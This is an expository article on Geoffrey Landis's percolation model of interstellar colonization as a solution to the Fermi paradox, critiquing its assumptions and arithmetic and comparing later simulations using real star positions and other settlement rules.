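# Landis's percolation model of galactic colonization and the Fermi paradox

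## Landis's question and the rules of the model

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the argument that some civilization should have colonized the galaxy long ago and the absence of any sign of visitors. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. The galaxy contains roughly a hundred billion stars, so if technological civilizations arise around even a tiny fraction of them, there should be many. A single civilization able and willing to travel between stars could start colonizing the others.

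In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, the astrophysicist Michael Hart (1975) estimated how long the first species to travel between stars would need to reach any given planet. He supposed that humanity was that species and that its ships flew at a tenth of the speed of light. They would first settle around each of the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light years of the Sun, and each colony would later send out ships of its own. With no pause between trips, the frontier would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. Pausing for about as long as a voyage takes would roughly double that time, and Hart set 2 million years as the upper limit. The galaxy is about 10 billion years old, 5,000 times that limit. Older civilizations would have had ample time to get here, so Hart concluded that there are probably none. The website Centauri Dreams, in *The Intergalactic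 Fermi Problem* (2026), still traces the paradox to Hart and the physicist Frank Tipler.

Hart added in passing that there was no real chance that the Sun would be overlooked. If the people of one nearby system ignored it, an expedition from one of their colonies or another neighbour would arrive within a few thousand years. Geoffrey A. Landis uses his model to argue against this claim.

In a paper first published in NASA's *Vision-21* proceedings (1993), Landis objected that rival solutions to the Fermi paradox assume an "unwarranted uniformity of motive". Hart had made the same objection earlier, arguing that an explanation based on motive works only if it holds for every race at every stage of its history. If the inhabitants of a planet of the star Vega devoted themselves to spiritual contemplation, that might explain why they did not visit Earth in 600,000 BC, but not why their descendants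 stayed at home a thousand years later, or why the peoples of Procyon, Sirius and Altair did the same. Civilizations might blow themselves up, run out of resources, prefer to stay at home, or colonize and leave Earth alone, but a single civilization that did none of these would fill the galaxy. Hart therefore gave up on motives altogether, while Landis looked for an explanation in which civilizations could differ and Earth would still go unvisited.

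Landis presented the result at Vision-21, a symposium on speculative technology that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored in Westlake, Ohio, on 30–31 March 1993. The *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society* published it in 1998 as *The Fermi Paradox* (volume 51, pages 163–166).

Landis borrowed the idea of percolation, the mathematics of how connected clusters form when sites or links in a network are open at random. Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012) compares it to liquid poured onto a porous material and moving from hole to hole. The liquid stops near the top if few holes connect. If many do, it flows all the way through, though it can leave dry pockets behind blocked holes. In Landis's model, settlers correspond to the liquid, and colonies that send out no ships correspond to the blocked holes. A critical probability separates expansions that always stop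 from those that can continue forever.

### The four assumptions

Landis lists four assumptions as critical, and he argues for some of them better than for others.

Landis assumes a maximum distance over which anyone can found a colony directly, which he calls a distance horizon. Settlers reach anything farther away in stages, from colony to colony. He reasons that interstellar travel is possible but slow and extremely expensive, citing a ship described by the physicist Freeman Dyson that would cost about a gross national product (the value of everything a country produces in a year) and take about 200 years to travel 4 light years, roughly the distance to the nearest star.

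The article he cites, Dyson's *Interstellar Transport* (1968), describes no such ship. Dyson sketched two craft driven by exploding hydrogen bombs. The slower could carry a town of 20,000 people at a cost of about one gross national product, but at 1,000 kilometres per second it would need some 1,200 years for the trip. The faster would take about 120 years and cost a tenth as much. Dyson does give a figure of 200 years, but as a forecast of when the first voyages might begin, because he expected 4% annual growth to have made the economy a thousand times larger by then.

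Dyson's growth forecast matters more than the mix-up. A ship that costs a year's output in 1968 would cost a thousandth of a year's output in the later economy he forecast, so expense alone is a poor reason for a permanent limit. Fuel does not limit either ship's range, because a craft coasting through empty space burns none. Longer trips do take more time and cause more wear. Hart had already listed ways for travellers to cope with long journeys, including suspended animation and ships on which several generations live and die. A limit probably exists, since no machine lasts for ever, but Dyson's figures do not show where it lies.

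Landis also assumes that nobody settles a star that already has a colony. He thinks an invasion across interstellar distances is enormously unlikely, which seems fair. But the assumption must also exclude peaceful newcomers, because a colony that founds no others stops expansion through its system only if ships from elsewhere cannot refit there and travel on, or settle an unused part of the system. Landis does not discuss such newcomers, though he mentions that a more complex model could let several civilizations colonize one star.

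In Landis's account, parent and daughter colonies have no cultural relationship. Messages take years to travel between them, and a new colony needs many hundreds of years before it can build starships. By then, he argues, it will have its own civilization, and its parent will have little or no control over it. Dyson had similarly counted "total independence" from the home government among the things colonists would certainly gain. The argument is convincing about political control, but Landis also needs the colony's wish to colonize to be independent of its parent's, and colonists could escape the parent's government while keeping most of what it taught them.

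Finally, only a small number of suitable stars lie within range. Landis counts a star as suitable if it has no companion star and resembles the Sun (spectral types F8 to G9, which cover temperatures and colours close to the Sun's). He found five such stars within 30 light years in the 1969 Gliese catalogue of nearby stars, so he guessed that N, the number of neighbours within direct travelling range, is about 5. Hart's settlers, by contrast, used all of the 100 nearest stars, and at that density about 340 stars would lie within 30 light years. With so many targets, a few colonies that refuse to go on make no difference, because their parent has already reached the stars beyond them. Landis's conclusion therefore relies on the assumption that people capable of interstellar travel still need a star much like their own.

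### The settlement rule

The model then runs as follows.

1. Begin with one colonizing civilization at its home star.
2. Every colonizing civilization founds a colony at each unsettled suitable star within the maximum travel distance.
3. Each new colony makes one random draw. With probability P it becomes a colonizing civilization, and with probability 1 − P a non-colonizing one.
4. Non-colonizing civilizations keep their stars and send out no ships.
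5. Repeat from step 2 with the new colonizing civilizations, until none of them has an unsettled star in reach.

Landis adds that a colonizing civilization with no free stars left around it will of necessity lose its drive.

Landis's own simulation used a cubic grid on which each star has six neighbours (east, west, north, south, above and below), with P set at one third. The home star settles all six, and on average two of them become colonizing civilizations. If these are the eastern and northern colonies, each has five neighbours besides the home star, but they share the one at the north-east corner, so they settle nine new stars. On average three of those nine colonies also become colonizers. If they are the colony farthest east, the one at the north-east corner and the one directly above the northern colony, they settle eleven more stars. After three generations there are 27 settled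 worlds, including the home star and the colonies that don't colonize.

Later colonizers already have fewer free neighbours. The home star had six, the next two colonizers averaged four and a half, and the three after them had fewer than four. The western colony is non-colonizing, and the star beyond it is still empty. Ships can reach that star only by a detour through a chain of worlds that all happen to colonize. If every route fails, the star remains in a void, a region that colonization has not reached. Expansion can also end with the first six colonies. The chance that all six are non-colonizing is (2/3)⁶, or about 9%.

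### One probability for every colony

Landis's model removes the weakness he complained of. A single colonizing civilization no longer ruins the explanation, because each of its colonies is also randomly assigned to colonize or not. Hart, discussing aliens who might have visited Earth and left, argued that a mechanism that worked 50% or even 90% of the time would not be enough. In Landis's model, a two-in-three chance of refusing to colonize can be enough to explain why aliens are not here, because it applies to every new colony and ships cannot travel past the colonies that refuse.

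Landis does, however, give every colony in the galaxy the same P. This assumption is fairly harmless by itself, although it seems to reintroduce uniformity. If half of all colonies, picked at random, had a chance of one half and the rest had a chance of one sixth, the average would be one third and the clusters would look the same as if every colony had a chance of one third. But the model does require the draws to be independent, so that a colony's chance does not depend on its parent.

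In this model every colony has a colonizing parent, because non-colonizing civilizations have no daughters. If colonies inherit some of the drive to colonize, P is higher for all of them. Landis based his guess of one third on our own civilization, which he thought equally likely to destroy itself, survive without expanding into space, or go on to settle other stars. The colonies, unlike humanity, descend from star-settlers, so his guess may well be too low for them.

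A higher P would change a number in the model but not its structure. The problem is more serious if the strength of the drive to colonize varies and daughter colonies inherit it. Suppose the same two kinds of colony, with chances of one half and one sixth, start in equal numbers, but each now founds only colonies of its own kind. The first kind produces three times as many colonizers and, if free stars are equally plentiful for both, three times as many daughters. In the next generation the ratio is nine to one. The average P rises from 0.33 to 0.42 and then to 0.47, though no individual culture has become more inclined to colonize.

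In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson based a theory of colonization on this sort of selection, and thanked Landis among others for comments. Hanson assumed that colonists' values vary or mutate, that colonies have enough autonomy to act on them, and that a wave of colonization can travel a long way before it meets another. Colonists who stay at the front of such a wave must move at the highest average speed that anyone can sustain, because slower ones fall behind and leave fewer descendants there. Far from the origin, the colonists at the frontier are therefore those whose values keep them there. The first two assumptions are close to Landis's own, so the result is awkward for him. It applies only partly to his model, though, because Hanson's ships fly much farther than the spacing between stars, and colonies that send out no ships can't block them. Selection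 also needs many generations, so it would have little effect on an expansion that dies out after three or four.

Others have argued that selection works in the opposite direction. Hanson quotes the astronomer Michael Papagiannis, who expected only civilizations that gave up material growth to survive, and Carl Sagan and William Newman, who thought that aggressive societies destroy themselves before they get far. *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel* (Centauri Dreams, 2017) also quotes Sagan and Newman, on a society of immortals for whom starflight is more dangerous than staying at home. These arguments might explain why few civilizations set out, but they are weaker for colonies. If adventurous people leave and cautious people stay, caution spreads on the home world while the adventurous people settle the next one.

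Simulation offers some evidence that inheritance and empty regions can coexist. In William Bainbridge's *Computer simulation of cultural drift* (1984), which predates Landis's paper, culture changes at random in matters of little practical value to a society's members. The resulting civilizations were irregular in shape and left habitable worlds near their home worlds uncolonized. Hanson cites the same simulation as a case where selection was evident even over fairly small distances. So selection doesn't necessarily fill every gap, at least at the scale Bainbridge studied.

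Carl Shulman replied to Hanson on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) that values may hardly mutate. A society that stores its values digitally could use error correction to copy them far more accurately than animals copy genes, which would leave selection little variation to act on. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, a later essay that generalizes Hanson's idea, also leaves open how strong the effect would be, partly because people with very different aims might all colonize early to avoid falling behind.

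Both doubts count against Landis. If nearly every civilization has a reason to colonize, P is high from the start. If values copy faithfully, a colonizing civilization's descendants also colonize, and P is close to 1 within that lineage. A single exception defeated the older explanations, and a single civilization that has learned to pass on its aims would do the same to Landis's. To keep P fixed and low, Landis has to assume that every colonizing civilization in the galaxy's history failed to pass on its aims, which is again a claim about all civilizations at all times.

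## When colonization stops and how large the empty regions are

How low P must be for colonization to stop depends on how many stars each colony can reach. The calculation is simplest on a branching tree, a galaxy in which every star has N neighbours and no two routes lead to the same star. A new colony there has N − 1 free neighbours, since the other one is its parent. If it colonizes, it settles all N − 1, and on average P × (N − 1) of them become colonizers too. The expansion can go on forever if that number is above 1, but if it is below 1, each generation of colonizers is on average smaller than the last and the expansion dies out. The critical probability is therefore Pc = 1/(N − 1), which is 0.2 with six neighbours. *Applications of Physics and Mathematics to Social Science* (2008) gives the same formula for networks without loops.

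An expansion below the threshold can still be large. On a tree where each site has N neighbours, the average number of colonies is N/(1 − P(N − 1)). With six neighbours, the average is 12 colonies if P is 0.1 and 120 if P is 0.19, and it grows without limit as P approaches the threshold of 0.2.

In real space, as on Landis's cubic grid, different routes can lead to the same star, so nearby colonizers share some of the stars they can reach. Each colonizer therefore founds fewer colonies than it would on a tree, and P has to be higher to compensate. Physicists have no exact formula for the cubic grid's threshold and find it by simulation. *Bond percolation on simple cubic lattices with extended neighborhoods* (2020) gives it as 0.3116, more than 50% higher than the tree's threshold.

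That number comes from simulations of site percolation, in which each site of a lattice is open with probability P and closed otherwise. The result applies to Landis's model because each star has at most one draw, and the outcome is the same whether the draw happens when settlers arrive or long before. If every draw had been made in advance, the colonizing worlds of an expansion would be the connected open sites around the home star, and its non-colonizing colonies would be the closed sites touching them. Below, "cluster" means only the colonizing worlds.

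### The three cases

Landis writes that if P is below Pc, colonization always ends after a finite number of colonies, and the outermost ones are all non-colonizing. On this account, Earth has had no visitors because every expansion stopped before it got here. But the separate regions colonized by many civilizations could together cover the galaxy, so the explanation works only if the number of independent civilizations is also low, as Wiley (2011) points out in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*.

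If P equals Pc, clusters have irregular, fractal shapes, and both the filled and the empty regions can be of any size. Earth could lie in a large empty region beside an equally large settled one. In an infinite galaxy, regions of every size would occur only if P were exactly Pc. The real galaxy is finite, so P only has to be close enough to Pc for the largest clusters and gaps to extend across much of it. In the abstract of the 1998 version, Landis claims this pattern whenever P is "on the order of Pc", which is too broad. That range includes twice Pc, where only about 1 star in 350 on the cubic grid would have no colonizing neighbour.

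If P is above Pc, clusters can grow indefinitely and fill all of space except for voids, each enclosed by non-colonizing civilizations. In the model, Earth is in one of these voids. The voids are small only when P is well above Pc. Even when P is high, an expansion can still fail in its first few generations.

Wiley adds that when P is high, very few civilizations, perhaps only two, would be enough to fill the galaxy, because their regions would overlap. Landis's rules don't allow this. The worlds around a void are already settled, and a second civilization can neither resettle them nor travel past them, so it can fill the void only if it arises inside. As long as nobody can resettle or pass through an occupied system, Landis's voids can remain even if many civilizations arise, which makes his explanation stronger above the threshold than Wiley thought. Below the threshold, Wiley's objection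 holds, because most of the stars between clusters are open to later civilizations.

### How much stays empty

Landis's one simulation used P = 1/3, slightly above the threshold Pc. The settled region has a ragged edge and large voids, as expected so close to Pc. The published picture is a flat slice through the three-dimensional result, so a void that looks closed may open to the outside above or below the slice. Landis calls the result typical but gives no grid size, number of runs or count of empty stars. The picture is therefore a fair illustration of the model, but it can't establish how large the voids typically are.

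Wiley ran the same settings, and the expansion halted with every colonizer enclosed by non-colonizing worlds. Wiley attributes this to a small enough P, although P = 1/3 is slightly above the critical value. An expansion can either halt or continue at that value, and these two runs are not enough to tell how common each outcome is.

The relevant quantity is the density of the endless cluster, which *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) defines as the fraction of all sites that belong to it. Landis does not use it, but under his rules it determines how many stars are settled. A star is settled if at least one of its neighbours belongs to an endless chain of colonizing worlds that doesn't run through the star itself. To be part of the endless cluster, the star must also have drawn "colonizing", which happens with probability P whatever its neighbours are like.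 The density is therefore P times the settled share, and

settled share = density of the endless cluster / P.

At P = 1/3, there are three settled stars for every star in the cluster. The fraction of stars that end up settled equals the chance that a colonizing civilization's expansion never stops, because an endless expansion requires the home star to have a neighbour in the cluster. If 60% of stars ended up settled, for instance, 40% of expansions would have died out, as Wiley's did.

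Below Pc the density is zero. Just above Pc, it grows as (P − Pc)^β. In three dimensions β is about 0.42, according to the exponents that Zhang, Fan and colleagues use for their simulations in *Extended-range percolation on lattices with cubic and non-compact neighborhoods in three dimensions* (2026). The rise is steep. If the law holds up to P = 1/3, the density at P = 0.316 is already half its value at P = 1/3. But the density starts from zero, so when P is barely above Pc, an endless expansion would still leave most stars empty. Landis's picture of a filled galaxy with small holes applies only at higher P. The law doesn't give the constant of proportionality, so it doesn't determine the settled share in his simulation.

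A limit on that share is easy to work out, however, and here Landis made a mistake. In the text in NASA's 1993 proceedings, he gives the probability that a given star is an isolated empty point as P to the power N. By his own definitions, a star stays empty if none of its neighbours colonizes. Each neighbour is non-colonizing with probability 1 − P, so the chance that all of them are is

(1 − P)^N.

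For Landis's simulation, with N = 6 and P = 1/3, this gives 8.8%, while his formula gives 0.14%. His formula also makes isolated empty stars more common as civilizations become more likely to colonize, when they should become rarer. At P = 0.9, it would make more than half of all stars isolated and empty, when the correct figure is one in a million. He probably wrote P where he needed 1 − P. The error weakens his own case, because it makes isolated empty stars look 64 times rarer than they are in his simulation.

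At least 8.8% of stars remain empty in an endless expansion at these settings, so at most 91.2% are settled. The 8.8% leaves out stars whose only colonizing neighbours are themselves cut off from the expansion, and those stars stay empty too. It is also the maximum share of stars that form voids of exactly one star, because the void is larger if any of the non-colonizing neighbours is itself unsettled.

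Landis also writes that the chances of larger voids scale with higher powers of P, but these too should be powers of 1 − P. Two adjacent stars on the cubic grid have ten other neighbours between them, so the chance that a given pair is cut off is at least (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%. Each star belongs to six such pairs, though, so voids of two stars could hold about as many stars as voids of one. At P = 0.6 the same reasoning gives 0.4% for a single star and 0.01% for a given pair, and larger voids become very rare.

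### Whether the galaxy is near the threshold

Landis estimated N at 5 from a count of nearby Sun-like stars and guessed that P was 1/3. He noted that these values put the galaxy "very near critical", with extremely large colonized regions and equally large empty ones. The paper gives a threshold only for a cubic grid with six neighbours. Stars don't sit on a grid, and the threshold for stars scattered at random is quite different.

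If stars are scattered at random, N is the average number of neighbours per star, and an average of P × N of them are colonizing. *Random Geometric Graphs*, a study of networks that link randomly placed points within a fixed distance, found by simulation that an endless cluster appears in three dimensions when the average number of linked neighbours reaches 2.74 ± 0.01. The threshold for Landis's model with randomly scattered stars is therefore Pc = 2.74/N.

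Research on overlapping spheres leads to the same number. If every colonizing star is surrounded by a sphere whose radius is half the maximum travel distance, two spheres touch or overlap exactly when their stars are within range of each other. Xun, Hao and Ziff (2020), in *Site percolation on square and simple cubic lattices with extended neighborhoods*, use the known result that an endless chain of overlapping spheres appears when their total volume, counting overlaps once for each sphere, reaches 0.34189 of the space. A sphere whose radius is the full travel distance has eight times the volume of each smaller sphere, so at that point it contains 8 × 0.34189 = 2.735 colonizing stars on average.

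On the six-neighbour cubic grid, the product of P and N at the threshold is only 1.87. It is higher for a random scatter of stars because neighbouring stars form more loops, so many more ships head for stars that another colony can also reach. In the scatter, almost half of all pairs of neighbours (15 in 32) are within range of each other, while no two neighbours of a grid star are. Grids behave more like the random scatter when ships can fly beyond the nearest stars. When Zhang and colleagues gave each site between 26 and 12,166 neighbours, arranged in a cube around it, the product stayed between 2.54 and 2.61.

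This comparison, which Landis did not make, undermines the claim that the galaxy is near critical. With N = 5, Pc is 2.74/5, or about 0.55, well above his guess of one third for P. With his numbers, every expansion stops. That would still explain why Earth has not been colonized, provided civilizations are rare, but the model would no longer produce very large settled regions next to very large empty ones.

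Five stars are also too few to show whether expansion would stop. If they are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true average, N, runs from 1.6 to 11.7. At the lower end, N would be less than 2.74, so no expansion could go on forever even if every colony sent out colonists. At the upper end, Pc would be 0.23, and P = 1/3 would be well above it.

The maximum travel distance, D, matters even more, because the number of stars within range, N, grows with the cube of D. Doubling D therefore multiplies N by eight and divides Pc by eight. Stars near the Sun follow the cube rule closely. *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood* (Cartin, 2018) uses a star map on which the average number of bright single neighbours rises from 3.11 within 4 parsecs (13 light years) to 10.4 within 6 parsecs, where the rule predicts 10.5.

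The table applies the cube rule and the threshold of 2.74 to Landis's five stars within 30 light years. These figures are new calculations, not his. When stars are scattered at random, some have more neighbours than others, so the chance that a star has no colonizing neighbour is e^(−PN) instead of (1 − P)^N.

| Maximum travel distance | N | Pc | Chance of no colonizing neighbour if P = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
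| 20 light years | 1.5 | none, every expansion stops | 61% |
| 30 light years | 5 | 0.55 | 19% |
| 40 light years | 12 | 0.23 | 1.9% |
| 60 light years | 40 | 0.07 | about 1 in 600,000 |

With P at one third, the galaxy is at the critical point when the range is about 35 light years. If ships could fly 18% farther than Landis assumed, expansions that always stop could instead continue forever, and at twice his range colonization would reach almost every star. Nothing in the model moves D or P towards the critical combination, so the galaxy would be near it only by coincidence, and would have to stay near it through every improvement in starship design.

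N changes just as drastically if settlers accept more kinds of stars. Reylé, Jardine and colleagues (2023), in *The 10 parsec sample in the Gaia era*, list 336 systems within 10 parsecs, or 32.6 light years, counting a double or triple star as one system. At that density about 260 systems lie within 30 light years, 50 times as many as Landis counted, and Pc falls to about 1%. Some of these systems contain only brown dwarfs, objects too small to shine steadily by nuclear fusion. *The Solar Neighborhood XLIV* (2018) reports 37 such systems. Leaving them out raises Pc only to about 1.2%.

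If every star system counts as a possible colony site, P = 1/3 is critical at a range of only 9.5 light years. At 30 light years, each star would have almost 90 colonizing neighbours on average, and the chance that any star in the galaxy had none would be negligible. At that range, Landis's guess for P would not explain empty regions. About 99 colonies in 100 would have to give up colonizing, which is close to the uniformity of motive that he set out to avoid.

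Before giving his estimates, Landis stressed that the "main features" of the model don't depend on its parameter values or the details of its assumptions. He expected that random star positions, the edges of the galaxy or several civilizations colonizing the same star would change the critical probabilities but not the overall picture.

Landis was right about the general form of the model. Cubic grids and random scatters both have a threshold, with finite clusters below it and an infinite one above it. Physicists also expect the exponents that describe clusters near the threshold to be the same for every lattice of a given dimension, as Zhang and colleagues note, even though the thresholds differ. Some stars in a random scatter stay empty for any P below 1, since a few will always happen to have no colonizing neighbour.

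But the Fermi paradox is about one particular star, and the existence of voids somewhere does little to explain why Earth should be in one. The chance that a given star has no colonizing neighbour depends heavily on the parameter values. In the table, for the same P, it is about one in five if ships can fly 30 light years and about one in 600,000 if they can fly 60.

The values could vary across the galaxy, because stars are closer together in some parts than in others. At Landis's P and a range of 30 light years, a region where the density of Sun-like stars is 65% higher than in the Sun's neighbourhood would be above the threshold. An expansion could then continue while it stayed in such a region and stop soon after leaving it.

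## Simulations with other settlement rules and real star positions

Voids last in Landis's model because chance decides only once whether a colony will colonize other worlds, and a non-colonizing world never changes. In *Spatial dispersion of interstellar civilizations*, Hair and Hedman (2012) gave every settled system a new chance to colonize at each time step. They kept the cubic grid but let ships travel diagonally, so a star could have up to 26 neighbours. A settled system could colonize all, some or none of them. Each step stood for 1,000 years, and ships flew at no more than 1% of the speed of light.

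Centauri Dreams reports that after 250 steps, the civilization most inclined to emigrate had spread about 500 light years, a fifth of the distance a ship could have covered in a straight line. At that pace it would fill the galaxy in less than 50 million years. Most large voids filled in regardless of the settings, and the largest that Hair and Hedman found was about 30 light years across. A star inside it would be at most 15 light years from the edge. Because humans have broadcast radio for about a century, Hair and Hedman thought it highly unlikely that the Earth could have stayed undiscovered in such a void. They concluded that their model did not support Landis's explanation.

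The voids close because of the new rule. If an empty star has one settled neighbour, with a 1% chance of colonizing it at each step, the star has an 8% chance of still being empty after 250 steps. With six such neighbours, that chance drops to about 3 in 10 million. Hair and Hedman therefore showed that voids close if colonies can change their minds, but not that they close under Landis's rules. Their assumption seems more natural, since some 10,000 human generations would have to uphold a refusal for it to last 250,000 years.

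### Real star positions

Cartin's study, first published in 2014, uses the actual positions of 5,481 star systems within 40 parsecs (130 light years) of the Sun. Two systems are neighbours if they are no farther apart than the maximum travel distance, D, so some have many neighbours and others have none. Cartin also ran the simulation with only the 2,182 "bright" stars, which are single stars of spectral class K or hotter. This excludes systems with more than one star and dim objects such as red dwarfs. A planet warm enough for life would have to orbit a red dwarf so closely that one side would probably always face the star.

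Each trial begins with every system empty, and the program then occupies systems one at a time in random order. A cluster here is a connected group of occupied systems, with no distinction between colonizing and non-colonizing worlds. A newly occupied system joins any cluster within its reach, sometimes linking two clusters into one. Cartin ran 1,000 trials for each value of D and averaged the cluster sizes at every stage. To get the result for a given P, he weighted the averages at each stage by the probability that exactly that many systems would be occupied if each system had probability P of being occupied.

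| Systems used | D in parsecs (light years) | Average N | Sun's cluster at P = 1 | Cartin's minimum P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,481 | 2 (6.5) | 1.84 | 91 | 0.390 |
| All 5,481 | 3 (9.8) | 5.83 | 2,111 | 0.146 |
| All 5,481 | 4 (13) | 13.4 | 5,138 | 0.088 |
| 2,182 bright | 4 (13) | 3.11 | 8 | 0.422 |
| 2,182 bright | 5 (16) | 5.88 | 1,926 | 0.246 |
| 2,182 bright | 6 (20) | 10.4 | 2,158 | 0.168 |

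At P = 1 every system is occupied, so only distance can keep settlers from reaching the Sun. Doubling the range from 2 to 4 parsecs raises the number of systems in the Sun's cluster from 91 to 5,138, or 94% of the map. The real clusters are probably larger, because surveys miss many faint stars far from the Sun and additional systems can only enlarge the clusters. At the density that Reylé and colleagues found within 10 parsecs, there should be about 21,500 systems within 40 parsecs, four times as many as on Cartin's map.

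Among the bright stars, much can depend on the Sun's exact position. With a range of 4.2 parsecs, the Sun belongs to a group of eight bright stars. Twenty-five other clusters are larger, and the largest has 922 stars. At 4.3 parsecs, the Sun's group joins that cluster, which then has 1,008 stars. Ships whose range was a third of a light year too short could therefore colonize more than 900 stars nearby and never reach us, even if their builders wanted to. Cartin suggests that the Sun may lie in a "galactic cul-de-sac".

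This works only if settlers cannot use red dwarfs or multiple stars even as places to refit. The nearest system, Alpha Centauri, is a triple star, so it does not count as bright. When Cartin included every system, the Sun was in the largest cluster at all three distances in the table.

James Nicoll gives a smaller example in Reactor's *The Fermi Paradox, Percolation, and Inbreeding* (2026). If ships can fly 6 light years, settlers from Earth can reach Alpha Centauri and Barnard's Star, and from Barnard's Star they can reach Ross 154. The route ends there, with four systems settled, including our own. A reader pointed out that Nicoll had left out Luhman 16, a pair of brown dwarfs just over a parsec from Alpha Centauri. Including it would bring the total to at least five.

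Such small groups are sensitive to the star catalogue. *On the maximum sufficient range of interstellar vessels* (2011), an earlier study by Cartin, put the Sun in a group of five systems at a range of 2 parsecs, while the largest group within 15 parsecs had 75. In his later study, the Sun's group at the same range has 91 systems. A few newly listed systems may have been enough to join the small group to the large one.

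Nicoll also describes the star map of the role-playing game *2300 AD*, in which ships can fly 7.7 light years at a time. Tau Ceti is about 12 light years from the Sun, but the route there is 60 light years long. That route must include at least seven intermediate colonies, and under Landis's rules all of them would have to be colonizing. At P = 1/3, the chance that they all are is at most about 1 in 2,200.

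Nicoll's own addition to the model is inbreeding. If each group of colonists carries 90% of the genetic diversity of the world it leaves, only about a third of the original diversity remains after ten generations of colonies. P would then fall with distance from the home world, and an expansion that began above the critical probability could still die out. This could happen without the colonists sharing a motive, which suits Landis's purpose. But colonists who can build starships could presumably carry stored eggs and sperm or, as a reader suggested, engineer their own genes.

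### Two meanings of P

Cartin writes that with P at 1/3 the Sun could remain unvisited by chance, "regardless of how far colonizing vessels could travel". This follows from how his simulation defines P, as the chance that a system is occupied. The Sun is one of the systems, so it is empty in two-thirds of trials even if ships can cross the whole map. For the same reason, once D exceeds about 3 parsecs, the Sun's chance of being in the largest cluster is almost proportional to P.

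In Landis's model, P is the chance that a colony sends out ships, so the Sun stays empty only if none of its neighbours does so. With 13.4 neighbours, Cartin's average for a range of 4 parsecs, the Sun has about a 0.4% chance of staying empty at P = 1/3, and this chance falls as the range grows. Cartin interprets P as the chance that one system launches a ship to another. Even then, each settled neighbour should give the Sun a separate chance of being reached, but the simulation makes only one draw for the Sun.

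The results at P = 1 do not have this problem, because colonists then settle every star that ships can reach under both rules. The figures for lower P describe Landis's model only if the occupied systems represent just the colonizing worlds.

The minimum values of P in the table come from averages over all trials. They probably mark the point where the average size of the Sun's cluster, counted as zero when the Sun is empty, reaches one system. Civilizations can still reach the Sun in some trials when P is lower. Cartin writes that none does at a range of 2 parsecs unless P is at least 0.39, but Alpha Centauri is only 1.3 parsecs away, so at P = 0.2 it and the Sun are both occupied in 4% of trials. The minimum values are also not percolation thresholds, because multiplying them by N gives between 0.7 and 1.75, well below the 2.74 needed for an endless cluster among randomly scattered stars.

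### Limits on nearby civilizations

Cartin (2015) used the same simulations in *Upper limits on the probability of an interstellar civilization* to work out how common star-faring civilizations near the Sun could be. For each system, he multiplied the chance that a civilization arises there by the chance that the system is in the Sun's cluster. The sum over all systems is the expected number of civilizations that reach us. Nobody seems to have come, so Cartin required this number to be below one.

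From planet surveys, he estimated 0.023 habitable planets per bright star, 0.31 per dim star and 0.017 per multiple system. The remaining unknown is the chance that a habitable planet produces a star-faring civilization. If P = 1 and ships can fly 7 parsecs (23 light years), that chance must be below 0.00171, or 1 in 585. At those settings, nearly every system on the map can reach the Sun, so 585 is roughly the map's total number of habitable planets.

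This limit is too strict. If the expected number of visiting civilizations were one, there would still be a 37% chance that none had come. Excluding a value with 95% confidence requires an expected number of about three, which loosens the limit to 1 in 195.

At lower P, Cartin's limits are too loose for Landis's model. His fitted formula gives about 1 in 50 for P = 1/3 and the same range. This differs from 1 in 585 mostly because the home system and the Sun must both be occupied, which happens in only one trial in nine. Under Landis's rules, the first civilization colonizes by definition, and at 7 parsecs it would have dozens of neighbours, so almost every expansion would reach the Sun and the limit would stay close to 1 in 585.

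At short ranges and low P there is no limit, because even if every habitable planet nearby produced a star-faring civilization, Cartin would expect fewer than one to reach us. But his map ends at 40 parsecs. He notes that if P is high enough for a cluster to span the galaxy, settlers could come from anywhere in it, and the limits would be far lower.

### Bounds on P and the sizes of civilizations

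A model can also apply chance to voyages instead of stars, so that each possible trip between two neighbours takes place with a fixed probability. Physicists call this bond percolation. On three common lattices, with 6, 8 and 12 neighbours per site, its thresholds are about 0.25, 0.18 and 0.12 respectively. Based on these thresholds, an inhabited planet is probably isolated or in a small group if the probability of a voyage is below about 0.1, and has probably been in contact with others if that probability is well above 0.2.

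However, the bounds depend on the guess for N. The threshold is roughly 1.5 divided by N, so with 26 neighbours, as on Hair and Hedman's grid, it is about 0.05. The absence of visitors also does not show that the probability is low, because civilizations may be rare. The same mathematics applies to signals, and *Spacetime contactability in Galactic civilization networks* (2026) uses it to study when civilizations within detection range of each other form a galaxy-wide network.

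Simple models of growth also suggest that civilizations would vary widely in size. Suppose new civilizations keep arising, colonies greatly outnumber them, and a civilization gains colonies in proportion to the number it already has. The number of civilizations with k colonies then falls roughly as 1/k², so civilizations with at least 1,000 colonies would be about a tenth as common as those with at least 100. This calculation leaves out extinction and competition for space. Under Landis's rules, colonies in the interior have no free stars left to settle, so growth depends on the size of the frontier, not the total number of colonies.

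Vukotić and Ćirković (2012), in *Astrobiological Complexity with Probabilistic Cellular Automata*, also found a power law, using a simulation that does include space. They used a flat square grid in which each cell's state represents its level of biological and technological development. The number of clusters above a given size fell as a power of that size, and the distribution changed strongly with time. According to Cartin, the technological civilizations were mostly around 100 parsecs across, and few were much larger. Vukotić and Ćirković found few clusters in the part of their results that matches the percolation solution of Landis and the physicist Osame Kinouchi.

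### Persistence and invasion percolation

Kinouchi (2001), in *Persistence solves Fermi Paradox but challenges SETI projects*, argued that colonization could leave large regions empty for a very long time even if it never stopped. In some processes where walkers spread at random, the share of sites that nobody has visited after time t is

U(t) = U∞ + C t^(−θ),

where U∞ is the share that nobody ever visits, C is a constant and θ determines how fast the rest declines. Physicists call this persistence. If θ is 0.5, a wait 100 times as long reduces the part above U∞ only tenfold. In Hair and Hedman's model, by contrast, an empty star with a fixed number of settled neighbours has the same chance of being settled at every step, so its chance of staying empty falls exponentially.

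Kinouchi compares humanity to an Amazonian tribe that outsiders have never contacted. Its members could reason that a global civilization with aircraft would have had time to reach every part of the world, and wrongly conclude that none exists. Kinouchi argues that we could only find ourselves in an unvisited place, even if such places are rare. Had a more advanced civilization come here long ago, our own would probably not have survived or even arisen.

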